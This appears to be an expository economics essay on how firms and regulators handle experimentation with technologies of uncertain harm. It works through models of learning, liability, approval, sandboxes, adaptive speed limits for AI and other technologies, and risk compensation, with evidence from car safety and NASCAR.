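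The mathematics is simplest when a good machine never fails. A single breakdown then proves that the design is bad, and everybody returns to the old machine for good. Let the old machine cost $s$ a year, let a breakdown cost $h$, let a bad machine break down $\lambda$ times a year on average, and let $r$ be the discount rate. A firm on its own uses the new machine as long as the chance that it is bad is below

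$$p^* = \frac{(r+\lambda)s}{(rh+s)\lambda}.$$

If $s = 1$ million, $h = 4$ million, a bad machine breaks down once a year and the discount rate is 10%, the firm tries the new machine as long as the chance that it is bad is no more than 79%. If the firm had to choose one machine forever, it would refuse the new one at any chance above 25%. The thresholds differ because the firm can switch back after the first breakdown. This is an option value too, but it favours trying the machine, because the firm can learn about it only by using it and can stop if the news is bad.

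Two firms that decided jointly would go further, up to 87.5%, because one breakdown informs both. When two firms decide independently, each learns from the other's trials without running them itself, so each has a reason to let the other go first. With the same figures, Keller and Rady's formulas imply that each firm gives the new machine its full effort only when the chance that the machine is bad is below 39%. At a chance of 50%, each gives it about 42% of its effort, so the two together run fewer trials than one firm would alone.

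A smaller effect works in the other direction. The two independent firms start experimenting at a chance of 81%, slightly above the lone firm's 79%. A period without bad news in one firm's trials encourages the other to start its own, and the first firm then learns from those. Keller and Rady call this the encouragement effect, and it is weaker than free-riding.

Keller and Rady's formulas can be used to estimate the effect of a check, though they do not model one. Suppose a test bench triggered half of all breakdowns before the machine went into service, at no cost. News would arrive as fast as before, but the average cost of a breakdown would halve, so the lone firm would experiment at up to a 92% chance that the design is bad, instead of 79%. A shared laboratory could also change this chance, $p$, directly, without either firm having to go first. If both firms put $p$ at 50% and the laboratory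 catches only half of all bad designs, a clean result still lowers $p$ to 33% and both firms then use the new machine fully, while a failed test ends the trials.

These results assume that a firm can survive a breakdown. If a breakdown costs 400 million instead of 4 million, the lone firm's limit falls from 79% to 2.7%, because switching back is worth little once the first breakdown has done most of the damage.

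### Harm that may already be under way

In Keller and Rady's model, a breakdown is visible at once. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, study harms that arrive late. They compare the problem to skating on ice that gets thinner further from the shore. At some unknown point the ice begins to crack, but in the model the skater can't hear it, and some time later the ice breaks. How badly he suffers depends on how far from the shore he is when it breaks, so he gains by turning back before then.

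In Liski and Salanié's model, a planner controls the level of something, such as carbon dioxide in the air or the number of people infected in an epidemic. Raising it above its previous maximum is an experiment, because doing so may cross an unknown threshold and trigger a catastrophe. The catastrophe strikes after a random delay, and the planner gets no warning before then. Liski and Salanié call the chance that past experiments have already triggered a catastrophe the *legacy* of the past.

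Suppose the last step had a 20% chance of crossing the threshold and the delay averages five years. After $t$ quiet years the legacy is

$$\frac{0.2\,e^{-t/5}}{0.8+0.2\,e^{-t/5}},$$

which is 8.4% after five years and 3.3% after ten. If the delay averages twenty years, the legacy is still 16% after five. Quiet years are good news, but when harm is slow they are weak evidence.

The planner's best response depends on two levels: $Q_E$, where she would stop experimenting if she knew that no catastrophe was under way, and $Q_D$, where she would want to be if she knew that one was coming.

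If $Q_D$ is below $Q_E$, retreating greatly limits the damage, so a planner who faces a large legacy stops experimenting and lowers the level. If no harm occurs, the legacy shrinks and she raises the level again. She returns at least to the highest level she had reached before, and goes on to untried levels if that level was below $Q_E$. Experimentation can therefore stop and later resume without any change in what the planner values. In Liski and Salanié's simulation of an epidemic, a planner who gives priority to preventing deaths begins with a complete lockdown. She then lets infections return to their starting level, and takes longer to do so if the initial legacy was larger.

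If $Q_D$ is above $Q_E$, retreating does little good, and the planner never retreats. She stops where the gain $g$ from raising the level slightly satisfies

$$g = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+r}\left[(1-\pi)\rho D + \pi D'\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the legacy, $D$ is the damage, and $\rho$ is the risk that a small further rise triggers a catastrophe. $D'$ is how much that rise would add to the damage of a catastrophe already under way. The fraction in front discounts for delay, where $\alpha$ is the yearly rate at which a catastrophe strikes once triggered and $r$ is the discount rate. The brackets contain a weighted average of the expected harm from starting a catastrophe and the harm from making one worse. When $D'$ is small, a larger legacy lowers this average, so the planner experiments more. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism, because a planner who expects that a catastrophe is probably coming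 anyway has less reason to forgo the gains available before it strikes.

They suggest that such beliefs may explain why Sweden was more lenient than Finland and Norway early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, had argued that the virus was essentially impossible to contain. But they didn't measure anyone's beliefs, so the example illustrates the idea without testing it. And in their model, a larger legacy leads to leniency only if retreating does little good.

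A faster detector would have to detect the crack before the collapse. Shortening the delay between crack and collapse also makes the legacy shrink faster, but it brings the damage forward and leaves less time to retreat. At a discount rate of 3%, cutting the average delay from twenty years to one raises the fraction in front of the brackets from 0.63 to 0.97, which by itself makes the planner stop earlier.

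Liski and Salanié do not include a detector of the crack, so the effects described here are inferred. Suppose a detector immediately detects 90% of cracks and never gives a false alarm. If it raises no alarm after the step with the 20% risk, the legacy falls immediately to 2.4%. Without the detector, the legacy would take about eleven and a half years to fall that far. Where retreating limits the damage, the planner could therefore resume experiments much sooner. She could also take them further, because an alarm would usually give her time to turn back. Where retreating does little good, the absence of an alarm would remove the reason for fatalism, and she might stop at a lower level than without the detector.

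### Learning by waiting or learning by doing

Two papers on artificial intelligence reach nearly opposite conclusions about how fast to adopt a technology whose harms are uncertain. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) finds that society should adopt it slowly. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) finds that adopting it sooner can be better.

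Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If this disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a future one seem less likely, and the speed of this learning doesn't depend on how many sectors use the technology. The best plan is to start with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and add the others gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later.

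In the model's numerical example, the new technology initially has a 20% chance of leading to a disaster, which would arrive after twenty years on average. The damage is between one and five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that have switched to the new technology cannot switch back. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

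In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology can spread more slowly for two reasons. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities, and faster growth makes the distant future count for more, so a short delay matters relatively little. Both effects are strong because they discount the future at 4%, close to the faster growth rate. Damage that starts at 1 million a year and lasts forever has a present value of about 71 million if it grows by 2.6% a year, and 500 million if it grows by 3.8%. The result also requires large damages, since faster growth speeds up adoption when the damage is smaller than the sector's output.

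Acemoglu and Lensman say that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation or something else can prevent misuse. A check that reduced the damage would do this. A check could also reduce the chance that a sector gets stuck, for example by requiring firms to show that they can switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman don't calculate this effect, but their adoption condition lets us do so. With the slower growth rate, a sector whose damage would be three times its output should switch after about 35 years. If its chance of getting stuck fell from 50% to 25%, it should switch after about 26 years.

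Gans objects to the assumption that news comes with time alone. In his two-period model people learn by doing: if the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out during the first period equals the scale on which they use it. He calls the alternative "lab learning". Suppose, then, that the region with the lakes can either rely on a one-year study that is certain to reveal any harm, or learn only from the lakes it has stocked. Working Gans's model through with the earlier figures, and without discounting, gives the share of lakes it should stock in the first year:

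| Source of news | Can the region remove the fish? | 30% chance of harm | 42% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year study | Yes | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| One-year study | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stocked lakes only | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stocked lakes only | No | 78% | 46% | 0% |

Stocking the lakes for a single year loses money on average if the chance of harm is above 40%. But if the region can learn whether the fish are harmful only by stocking them, and can remove them later, it should stock every lake even at 50%. It expects to lose 2.5 million in the first year, but then has an even chance of earning 10 million in the second. If it can't remove the fish, it should stock only some of the lakes, to limit the possible permanent harm. The chance to learn then leads it to stock some lakes at a 42% chance of harm, when it would otherwise stock none, and to leave some unstocked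 at 30%, when it would otherwise stock them all.

Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They leave the case where early adoption helps people learn to future work. Gans accepts that testing before release works in many fields, such as medicines and building codes, but doubts that it works as well when harm depends on how people respond to a technology. His examples are a social media algorithm that looks harmless at first but changes behaviour more broadly once in use, and generative AI in schools, where a short test might show students losing motivation but miss new ways of learning that develop later. Similarly, no test in 1908 could have revealed the smog that petrol cars would cause. So neither assumption is right in general, and a single technology can have some harms that people can recognise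 before widespread adoption and others that appear only after it.

Verification infrastructure can change which assumption holds, because a new test may let people discover through study a harm they could previously discover only through use. Neither paper works out the effect on experimentation, but readers can do so from the table. Replacing learning by doing with a one-year study never increases first-year stocking, and usually reduces it. A study that produces results before the first season can increase or reduce it. If the region cannot remove the fish and the chance of harm is 50%, first-year stocking rises from zero to a 50% chance of stocking every lake. If the chance of harm is 30%, average stocking falls from 78% to 70%, but the region no longer stocks harmful fish. The study is also an experiment, so some experimentation moves from the lakes to the laboratory.

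Gans also considers measures that reduce the damage instead of detecting it. In his model, when people learn by doing and can reverse the step, these measures strengthen the overall case for early use. If the damage to the lakes fell from 25 million to 15 million a year, the region should stock every lake at any chance of harm up to 80%, instead of 57%. Gans argues that the measures weaken the case, because there is less harm to avoid by learning about it, but this is true only of the learning motive.

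His advice to learn by doing holds only if use reveals the harm fairly soon. In his model, full use in the first period always reveals it by the second, but with DDT this took decades. When harm takes that long to show, a year of wider use teaches people little and adds to the legacy that Liski and Salanié describe.

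## What models say about approval, withdrawal, sandboxes and speed limits

The planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model counts all the harm a new technology might do. A firm usually counts only part of it, so a regulator may want to limit what the firm can try. The regulator can check a product before release, order its withdrawal afterwards, make the firm pay for harm, or cap how many people use the product at first. These approaches differ in how many trials they allow and in whether the firm or the regulator discovers the harm.

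### Testing before release and learning after it

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) divides the life of a product into two phases. In the first, the firm pays for tests whose results are public. In the second, the product is on the market, where more evidence arrives at no direct cost, but a bad product harms people. An ideal planner would use three thresholds for the probability that the product is good. She would abandon testing if the probability fell below the lowest, release the product once the probability reached the highest, and withdraw a released product if the probability later fell below the middle one.

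An unregulated firm in this model earns the same from a good product as from a bad one, because buyers can't tell them apart. It therefore releases the product at once, without tests, and never withdraws it. Henry and colleagues count only the tests as "experimentation". But a release is also a trial, and a rule that makes firms test first can increase the number of tests while reducing the number of releases.

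Liability makes the firm pay for the harm its product does. Full liability would lead the firm to choose exactly as the planner would if the firm also captured all the product's benefits, but a vaccine maker earns only part of the value of preventing illness. In a simplified version of the model with invented figures, a good vaccine is worth 100 to society, of which the firm earns 40. A bad one costs society 60 on balance, after counting the 40 that the firm still earns by selling it. Full compensation is therefore 100, which leaves the firm with a loss of 60. The firm then sells the vaccine only if the chance that it is good is above 60%, although society gains on average at any chance above 37.5%.

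Lowering the liability to 64 makes the firm's threshold 37.5% too. The firm now receives 40% of society's gain from a good vaccine and bears 40% of its loss from a bad one, but it still pays the whole cost of testing. Suppose a conclusive test costs 20:

- If the vaccine has a 30% chance of being good, testing is worth 10 to society but −8 to the firm, so the firm drops the vaccine.
- If the chance is 50%, society gains 30 from testing first and 20 from an untested release. The firm gains nothing from testing and 8 from an untested release, so it skips the test.

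Henry and colleagues prove that, even under the best possible liability rule, the firm in the full model still gives up on doubtful products too early and releases promising ones too early.

Instead of holding the firm liable, a regulator can order it to withdraw the product once the evidence is bad enough. If both rules lead to withdrawal at the same point, the firm tests doubtful products for longer under withdrawal orders than under liability, because it keeps whatever a bad product earned before the order. If tests are cheap, it also releases products earlier.

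### The case for lenient approval

Under authorisation, the regulator controls both release and withdrawal, but the firm still decides whether to pay for tests. Suppose there is no liability for the vaccine with a 30% chance of being good. If the regulator insists on the conclusive test, the firm expects to earn 12 from a test that costs 20, so it drops the vaccine. If the regulator instead accepts a test that costs 12 and catches two thirds of bad vaccines, the firm expects to earn about 21, more than the test costs, so it runs the test. Society then gains 4 on average, less than the 10 it would gain from the conclusive test but more than it gets if nobody tests the vaccine.

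The argument is weaker where the firm captures nearly all of a product's value. Such a firm tests too many doubtful products, since it also profits from the bad ones that slip through. A stricter approval standard would discourage this, but Henry and colleagues find that liability does so better and lets the regulator keep the standard at its ideal level. A regulator with both tools therefore never sets the standard above the ideal. Where the benefits to other people are large, she should set it below the ideal and remove liability altogether. Subsidies would weaken the case for leniency. In the example, a payment of slightly more than 8 would persuade the firm to run the conclusive test.

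Henry and colleagues see this pattern in practice. Makers of ordinary consumer products face mainly liability, aircraft makers face some approval and substantial liability, and drug makers face mainly approval. Drugs take twelve years on average from pre-clinical testing to US approval, while Boeing's 737 MAX took 394 days from first flight to certification. This is a weak test of the model, because it covers only three industries, which Henry and colleagues ranked by their own judgement of the benefits to others. The pattern also doesn't show that regulators were lenient to the right degree. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed before the US government grounded the plane. American courts have also departed from the theory, since the Supreme Court shielded makers of approved medical devices from some lawsuits in 2008 but didn't give drug makers the same protection in 2009.

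### When a regulator should promise not to reopen a decision

The power to withdraw a product has a drawback, because firms anticipate it. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) studies activities whose effects become known only once they are under way, and which cost something to undo. In the model, the regulator should never block an activity in advance if its expected value to society is positive. If the expected value is negative, she should block it only if undoing it would cost too much. Otherwise, she should allow it for a while and learn from it.

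Firms may not cooperate if the regulator might later shut them down. Suppose a company could drill for oil in a sensitive area for four years, at a profit of 2 a year. There is an even chance that society, including the company, gains 10 a year or loses 6 a year, and the first year will reveal which. Closing the site costs the company 12. After a bad first year the regulator would close it, because three more years of drilling would cost society 18. The company therefore expects to earn 2 in the first year, and then either earn 6 over the next three years or pay 12 to close. That is an average loss of 1, so it doesn't drill.

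If the regulator promises not to reopen the decision, the company drills, and society gains 8 on average. Society would gain 11 if the company drilled and the regulator could still close the site, but the government would have to pay the company at least 1 to drill on those terms. Ottaviani and Wickelgren also consider a promise to close the site only for more serious harm. They doubt this would work, because outsiders can easily see whether a regulator has reversed an approval but can hardly tell what standard she applied.

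The promise makes sense only if the activity has a positive expected value even when nobody can stop it, after accounting for any possible catastrophe.

The threat of reversal can also improve a firm's behaviour. Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest that Facebook limited the forwarding of messages on WhatsApp partly to gain goodwill with policymakers. But firms can also make it harder for a regulator to correct mistakes after release. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, the European Commission thought integrating the two services would be technically difficult. Facebook integrated them anyway, which made a later break-up more expensive. In the model, a firm that can choose how costly its project is to undo always makes it costlier than is best for society.

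### Who looks for the harm

Expected intervention affects firms before they have a product. In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus model a firm that divides limited resources between developing a product and investigating its possible harm. The regulator can act only once the product is on the market. When the harm is known, she chooses between a ban and a fine that leaves the product on sale. If the harm is unknown, the regulator can investigate it or try to ban the product without proof.

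Suppose the product would earn 10. The firm's chance of developing it equals the share of resources spent on development, and its chance of discovering the harm equals the remaining share, which is spent on investigation. If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown and fines those whose harm is known, investigating can only cost the firm money, so it spends everything on development. If the regulator instead bans every product whose harm is unknown and allows those whose harm is known after a fine of 4, the firm does best by splitting its resources equally. It then has a 50% chance of developing the product and a 50% chance of knowing the harm, so a product stays on the market only a quarter of the time. If the fine took the whole 10, the firm would have no reason to develop the product or investigate its harm.

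Figueroa and colleagues find that, in general, rules that lead the regulator to act efficiently after a product's release leave the firm no incentive to investigate before release. To get firms to investigate, society has to accept some bad decisions by the regulator, for example by letting the regulator ban products without proof even when the expected harm is small.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on who can investigate more cheaply. In aerospace, regulators have established ways to evaluate harm, and firms lose a lot by diverting engineers from development, so the regulator should do most of the investigating. Digital platforms, however, can investigate more cheaply than their regulators. Each competing firm investigates less than a monopolist would, but the chance that at least one discovers the harm can be higher because there are more of them.

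### Taxes and sandboxes when beliefs differ

A firm and a regulator may also disagree about how likely harm is. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model a developer who is more optimistic than the regulator, by an amount the regulator can't observe. They write about AI, but the argument applies to any product with uncertain effects on other people.

Suppose a program has a million potential users, each willing to pay 10 for it. If the program is harmful, each user causes damage of 100 to other people. The regulator thinks the chance that it is harmful is 30%, and the developer thinks it is 5%. If the government taxes the actual damage, the developer expects to pay 5 per user and releases the program to everyone. The regulator expects damage of 30 per user and would not release it. The tax would work if the two agreed on the chance of harm, because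 the developer would then expect to pay as much in tax as the regulator expects in damage.

The government could instead charge 30 per user in advance, based on the regulator's own estimate. This prevents a full release, but the developer may still want to try the program on some users to learn whether it is harmful. An optimistic developer expects the trial to find no harm, so it values the trial more than the regulator does. Suppose a trial on 500,000 users is certain to reveal any harm, and that in smaller trials the chance of revealing it is proportional to the square root of the number of users. If the periods before and after the trial count equally, the model's formula gives an ideal trial of about 61,000 users by the regulator's estimates, but the developer would choose about 113,000.

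A further adjustment to the tax could correct this, but the regulator would have to know what the developer believes. Asking the developer doesn't help, because it would claim to be pessimistic to pay less tax.

Guerreiro and colleagues show that the regulator can avoid the problem by setting quantities directly. She first either permits immediate release or requires a sandbox with a limited number of users, here 61,000. After the trial, she either permits full release or orders withdrawal. The developer fills the sandbox whatever it believes, because every user brings in revenue. This achieves the best outcome even if the developer can't afford to pay for all the damage it causes.

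The sandbox may raise or lower the number of trials, depending on the alternative. It allows 61,000 initial users, compared with a million under free release and none under a ban. A trial of this size has only a 35% chance of revealing whether the program is harmful. If it reveals nothing, the regulator keeps the program off the market.

"Best outcome" here means best according to the regulator's beliefs. If the developer's 5% estimate is right, everyone should have had the program from the start. The result also requires that withdrawal stops the harm. If nobody can reverse the first release, the regulator has to permit or forbid the program at once, and in this example she forbids it.

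### A quota when the developer learns in private

The sandbox produces public results, but a developer may also learn things during research that it keeps to itself, and the regulator may not know what the developer could learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for the rule that gives the regulator the best worst-case result across all the ways the developer might learn. They assume that research is irreversible and that, given the same evidence, the developer always wants to take research at least as far as the regulator does.

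Suppose the next stage of work on an engineered microbe brings a gain of 10 if the microbe is safe. If it is harmful, the developer loses 20 and society loses 100. The developer continues if it thinks the chance of harm is below 33%, while society would want it to continue only below 9%. So whenever bad news makes the developer stop, society wants it to stop too. Between 9% and 33%, however, the developer continues when society would want it to stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism.

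Their solution is a fixed fee for taking part and a hard quota on how far development may go. The fee is the same however much research the developer does, so once paid it doesn't affect the decision to continue, and the developer can still stop if it gets bad news. A tax on each stage would distort that decision. If the developer thought the chance of harm was 5%, the next stage would be worth 8.5 to the developer and 4.5 to society, but a tax of 9 would stop it from going ahead.

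The quota protects society when a long period without an accident keeps the developer just confident enough to continue, even though the danger is still too high for everyone else. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that under rules without a hard quota, such as a constant tax on each unit of research, society's worst-case loss can be unlimited.

The quota also stops a developer who has strong private evidence that the technology is safe, because the regulator can't tell strong optimism from weak. A fixed quota is therefore suitable mainly for the short run, while the regulator is learning nothing herself. If she learns, the quota should change with her beliefs.

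### Speed limits that change with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, extend the analysis to technologies about which people learn both by doing and by waiting. An adaptive speed limit is a cap on the scale of the technology at each date, which the regulator adjusts as she learns. They prove two theorems about it:

1. The regulator works out how far she would take the technology at each date if she controlled it herself, given what she knew by then. Using this as the cap gives the best guaranteed result, whatever else the firm learns and however much more the firm gains from success, or less it suffers from harm, than society does.
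2. If the technology can take only a finite number of levels, this is the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator would never later want to replace with a better one.

An example shows the advantage over a fixed cap. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of being harmful and is otherwise safe. At full scale, it brings society a gain of 10 a year if it is safe and a loss of 60 a year if it is harmful. Only two years count, and nobody can scale the technology back. Using it at a tenth of full scale for one year will reveal whether it is harmful. The firm bears little of the harm, so it always scales up as far as the cap allows.

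Over the two years, society gains an average of 6 with a cap fixed at full scale and 0.6 with a cap fixed at a tenth. It gains 8.7 if the cap starts at a tenth and rises to full scale only after good news. This adaptive cap allows almost as much use in the second year as the cap fixed at full scale, but a harmful technology causes a loss of 6 a year instead of 60.

The second theorem matters because regulators can break promises. A regulator who has promised to keep the cap at a tenth will want to raise it after good news, and one who has promised to raise it regardless will want to keep it low after bad news. The adaptive cap already responds to news the way a regulator would want it to.

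The firm may also go more slowly than the cap allows, perhaps because it knows something the regulator doesn't or wants to keep the technology small until more news arrives. The difficult part of the proof shows that this caution never leaves society worse off. Going slowly can also give people time to make the technology safer, for example by developing a vaccine. Koh and Sanguanmoo report that both theorems still hold when the regulator takes this into account.

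### The designs compared

| Design | What is checked | When | Predicted effect on trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Harm to others | After release | Firms test too few doubtful products and release some promising ones too early |
| Withdrawal orders | Evidence from use | After release | Firms test more doubtful products than under liability |
| Lenient approval | Test results | Before release and during use | Firms test more products than under strict approval, and release more harmful ones |
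| Promise not to reopen | Expected effects | Before release only | Firms start projects that the risk of closure would deter |
| Efficient fines and bans | Harm, if anyone has found it | After release | Firms put their resources into development and don't investigate harm |
| Sandbox | Effects on limited users | Between first and full release | Fewer first users than under free release, more than under a ban |
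| Fee and fixed quota | Amount of development | Throughout development | Development is free up to the quota and stops there |
| Adaptive speed limit | Scale, given the latest evidence | At every date | Trials start small and grow after good news |

Most of these results assume that harm grows with the scale or duration of use, so that a small trial is safer than a large one and withdrawing a technology limits the damage. But an engineered virus that escapes from a trial with ten people could do as much damage as one that escapes from a trial with a million. For such a technology, a cap on users gives little protection, and a check has to catch the danger before the first use.

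The regulator also has to measure what she limits. Counting the users of a program is much easier than measuring how far a laboratory has taken secret research. In most of the models she wants what is best for society, although Henry and colleagues acknowledge that industries can capture their regulators. Figueroa and colleagues assume a different bias, in which the regulator cares about consumers but not profits, so she tends to investigate too much and ban too readily unless the rules restrain her.

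Each model has only one firm, except where Figueroa and colleagues consider competition. A single-firm model can't show a costly check driving out small firms, as the testing rig did in the boiler example.

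## Whether added safety is spent on added risk

People who claim that good checks lead to more experiments are predicting risk compensation, in which people respond to added safety by taking more risks. Road-safety researchers usually treat this response as a problem because it offsets some of the safety a measure was meant to provide. Supporters of the claim hope for this response, but they are right to welcome it only if the extra experiments are worth their residual risk.

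### How many more trials a check can support

In the earlier model, 1% of projects would cause a catastrophe and the laboratory catches 95% of these. A project that a firm submits then has a 0.05% chance of ending in catastrophe, a twentieth of the original risk. If the number of projects rises more than twentyfold, the expected number of catastrophes is higher than it was without the laboratory. A thousand submitted projects carry a chance of

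$$1-(1-0.0005)^{1000} \approx 39\%$$

of at least one catastrophe, almost the same as 50 unchecked projects.

A twentyfold rise is most plausible where fear has kept the number of trials close to zero. If firms ran no projects before the laboratory opened, the first approved project raises the expected number of catastrophes. That project can still be worthwhile. For the firm that bears all the damage, each project was worth $8.15 million after subtracting $2.5 million in expected damage. On average, a thousand projects would therefore bring a net gain of $8.15 billion and cause half a catastrophe.

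This reasoning assumes that somebody survives to collect the gains. At this residual risk, 100 projects a year carry a 5% chance each year of a catastrophe that ends everything, and an even chance of one within 14 years. A constant catch rate, however good, only delays the catastrophe. If testers halved the residual risk every year, the chance of it ever happening would stay below 10%. But if the number of projects also doubled every year, the risk would remain at 5% a year.

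### When safety work backfires

Compensation would have to reach the twentyfold figure to cancel the check. *Notes on risk compensation*, by the economist Philip Trammell (2024), works out how much compensation to expect from a single actor. His running example is an AI laboratory, but the model fits anyone who deploys something risky.

Other people first do an amount $S$ of safety work. The laboratory then chooses $C$, which measures how capable its system is or how widely it deploys it. The chance that no catastrophe happens is $e^{-C/S}$. If all goes well, the laboratory gets $C + k$, and if not, it gets zero. So $k$ is the value of doing without the technology, compared with suffering the catastrophe. The laboratory maximises

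$$(C+k)\,e^{-C/S},$$

which gives $C = S - k$ when $S$ is greater than $k$, and no deployment otherwise. When it deploys, the chance of survival is $e^{-(1-k/S)}$. These are the chances for a few invented values:

| Safety work $S$ | $k=0$ | $k=1$ | $k=-1$ | $k=1$, with $C$ at most 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 100% | 14% | 100% |
| 2 | 37% | 61% | 22% | 61% |
| 4 | 37% | 47% | 29% | 47% |
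| 10 | 37% | 41% | 33% | 74% |
| 100 | 37% | 37% | 36% | 97% |

With $k=0$, the laboratory doubles its capabilities whenever others double the safety work, so compensation is full and survival never improves. With $k=1$, which is surely the usual case, doing without the technology is better than the catastrophe. Safety work then backfires, because the technology is at first too dangerous to deploy and hurts nobody, but more safety work makes it worth deploying. With $k=-1$, the laboratory would rather suffer the catastrophe than do without the technology, and compensation is only partial.

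Trammell compares safety work to an improvement in carrot farming. When carrots become cheaper, people buy more of them, but they may buy more potatoes, fewer, or the same number. Carrots stand for capabilities and potatoes for survival. Twice as much safety work lets the laboratory have twice the capabilities at the same risk, so it chooses more capabilities, but the chance of survival may rise, fall, or stay the same.

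The laboratory is acting rationally, because with $k=1$, doubling the safety work from 1 to 2 raises its expected value from 1 to 1.21. But for somebody who gains nothing from the technology and would suffer the same catastrophe, expected value falls from 1 to 0.61. Whether the extra risk is worth taking depends on who benefits as well as who bears the loss.

The last column of the table adds a limit to the benefits of capabilities. Once the laboratory reaches that limit, it gains nothing by taking more risk, so extra safety improves survival. Trammell thinks this U-shape is typical and gives aviation as an example. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would travel in them and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once people were flying widely, further safety work greatly reduced the crashes per flight, because flying recklessly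 would save passengers little time or money.

So he expects compensation to be more than full when the actor prefers doing without to catastrophe and does far less than it would if safety were no concern. He thinks compensation is usually less than full in practice, partly because people take time to respond. This delay also makes the long-run effect hard to measure.

The laboratory may also misjudge how effective the safety work is. If the laboratory with $k=0$ believes the work is twice as effective as it really is, survival falls from 37% to 14%, much as false assurance from a bad testing laboratory did harm. If it believes the work is half as effective as it really is, survival rises to 61%. Trammell advises looking for safety work that makes a moderate system much safer without making an extreme one much safer, or combining safety work with a cap on $C$, which the speed limits in the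 previous section provide.

The replies to his post mostly concern whether the conditions hold for AI. One commenter argued that compensation requires "meaningful restraint", and saw little of it in 2024. If developers are already going as fast as they can, they have no caution to relax, so safety work is purely beneficial. The commenter added that much safety research also shows people how large the risks are, which brings their estimates closer together and makes an unusually optimistic developer less likely to press ahead alone. Trammell agreed that there was little restraint at the time, but thought there might be more once systems offered enormous benefits at large risk.

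Another commenter doubted that developers and safety researchers want different things, and thought they disagree mainly about the facts. Trammell wasn't convinced that their preferences are the same, but accepted that factual disagreement could matter more. Such disagreement changes the argument only if it is about how much *further* safety work would help. A third commenter suggested telling people whenever a project has reduced risk by less than they believe, and Trammell agreed.

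Another objection was that some uses of AI carry no risk of catastrophe, whereas the formula gives every positive $C$ some risk. Trammell answered that $C = 0$ can stand for the most capable system that is still completely safe. The result doesn't depend on the exponential curve either. If survival is $1 - C^2/S$ and $k=0$, the laboratory chooses a two-thirds chance of survival whatever the value of $S$.

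### What drivers did with safer cars

The most famous evidence comes from road safety. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required cars to have seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, windshields that resist penetration, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman found evidence that drivers had taken more risks since then. He was most confident that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023).

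Peltzman related national trends in published death figures to economic and other variables. According to Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Peltzman concluded that deaths outside cars offset any lives saved inside them. In that case, drivers would have become safer while pedestrians and cyclists faced more danger.

Later studies with better data mostly contradicted Peltzman. Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, examined 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes from 1975 to 1978, adjusting for each vehicle's type and age. He estimated that the federal standards prevented about 37,000 deaths in those four years. Regulated cars also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's explanation requires them to have had more.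 Robertson's data are better suited to the question than national totals, which can't show which cars hit the pedestrians.

Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, used trends over time, as Peltzman had. They found some offsetting behaviour, but the engineering benefits of the safety devices appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with a richer data set and found little or no offset. On ordinary roads, drivers seem to have offset only a small part of the added safety by taking more risks. Trammell warns against concluding that the effect doesn't exist, since everyone would drive more carefully with a metal spike on the steering wheel pointing at their chest.

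### What racing drivers did

Road data are hard to interpret partly because weather, laws and drivers differ from place to place. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, instead studied NASCAR, the American stock-car racing organisation. Their data covered 1972 to 1993, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). Sobel told the Insurance Journal, in *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), that they could compare the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather as the cars became safer. The drivers had more accidents but were less likely to be injured, as The New Zealand Initiative's *Does society's suppression of risk actually increase risk-taking behaviour?* reports, so riskier driving offset only part of the added safety.

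Shortly before NASCAR introduced a safer vehicle, the Car of Tomorrow, Nesbit predicted in Jayski's *Study* (2007) that crashes would settle at a higher rate once teams had got used to it. Andrew Maness later analysed 662 races from 1994 to 2013. According to the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014), he found that recklessness rose by as much as 3.8% for each 10% improvement in driver safety. The Car of Tomorrow, together with a head and neck restraint and softer track barriers, increased the number of wrecked vehicles by 3.6%. This agrees with Nesbit's forecast, although it doesn't isolate the effect of the new car. If injuries are proportional to both recklessness and the danger of a given manoeuvre, a driver who becomes 3.8% more reckless in a car that is 10% safer still has about 6.6% less risk of injury.

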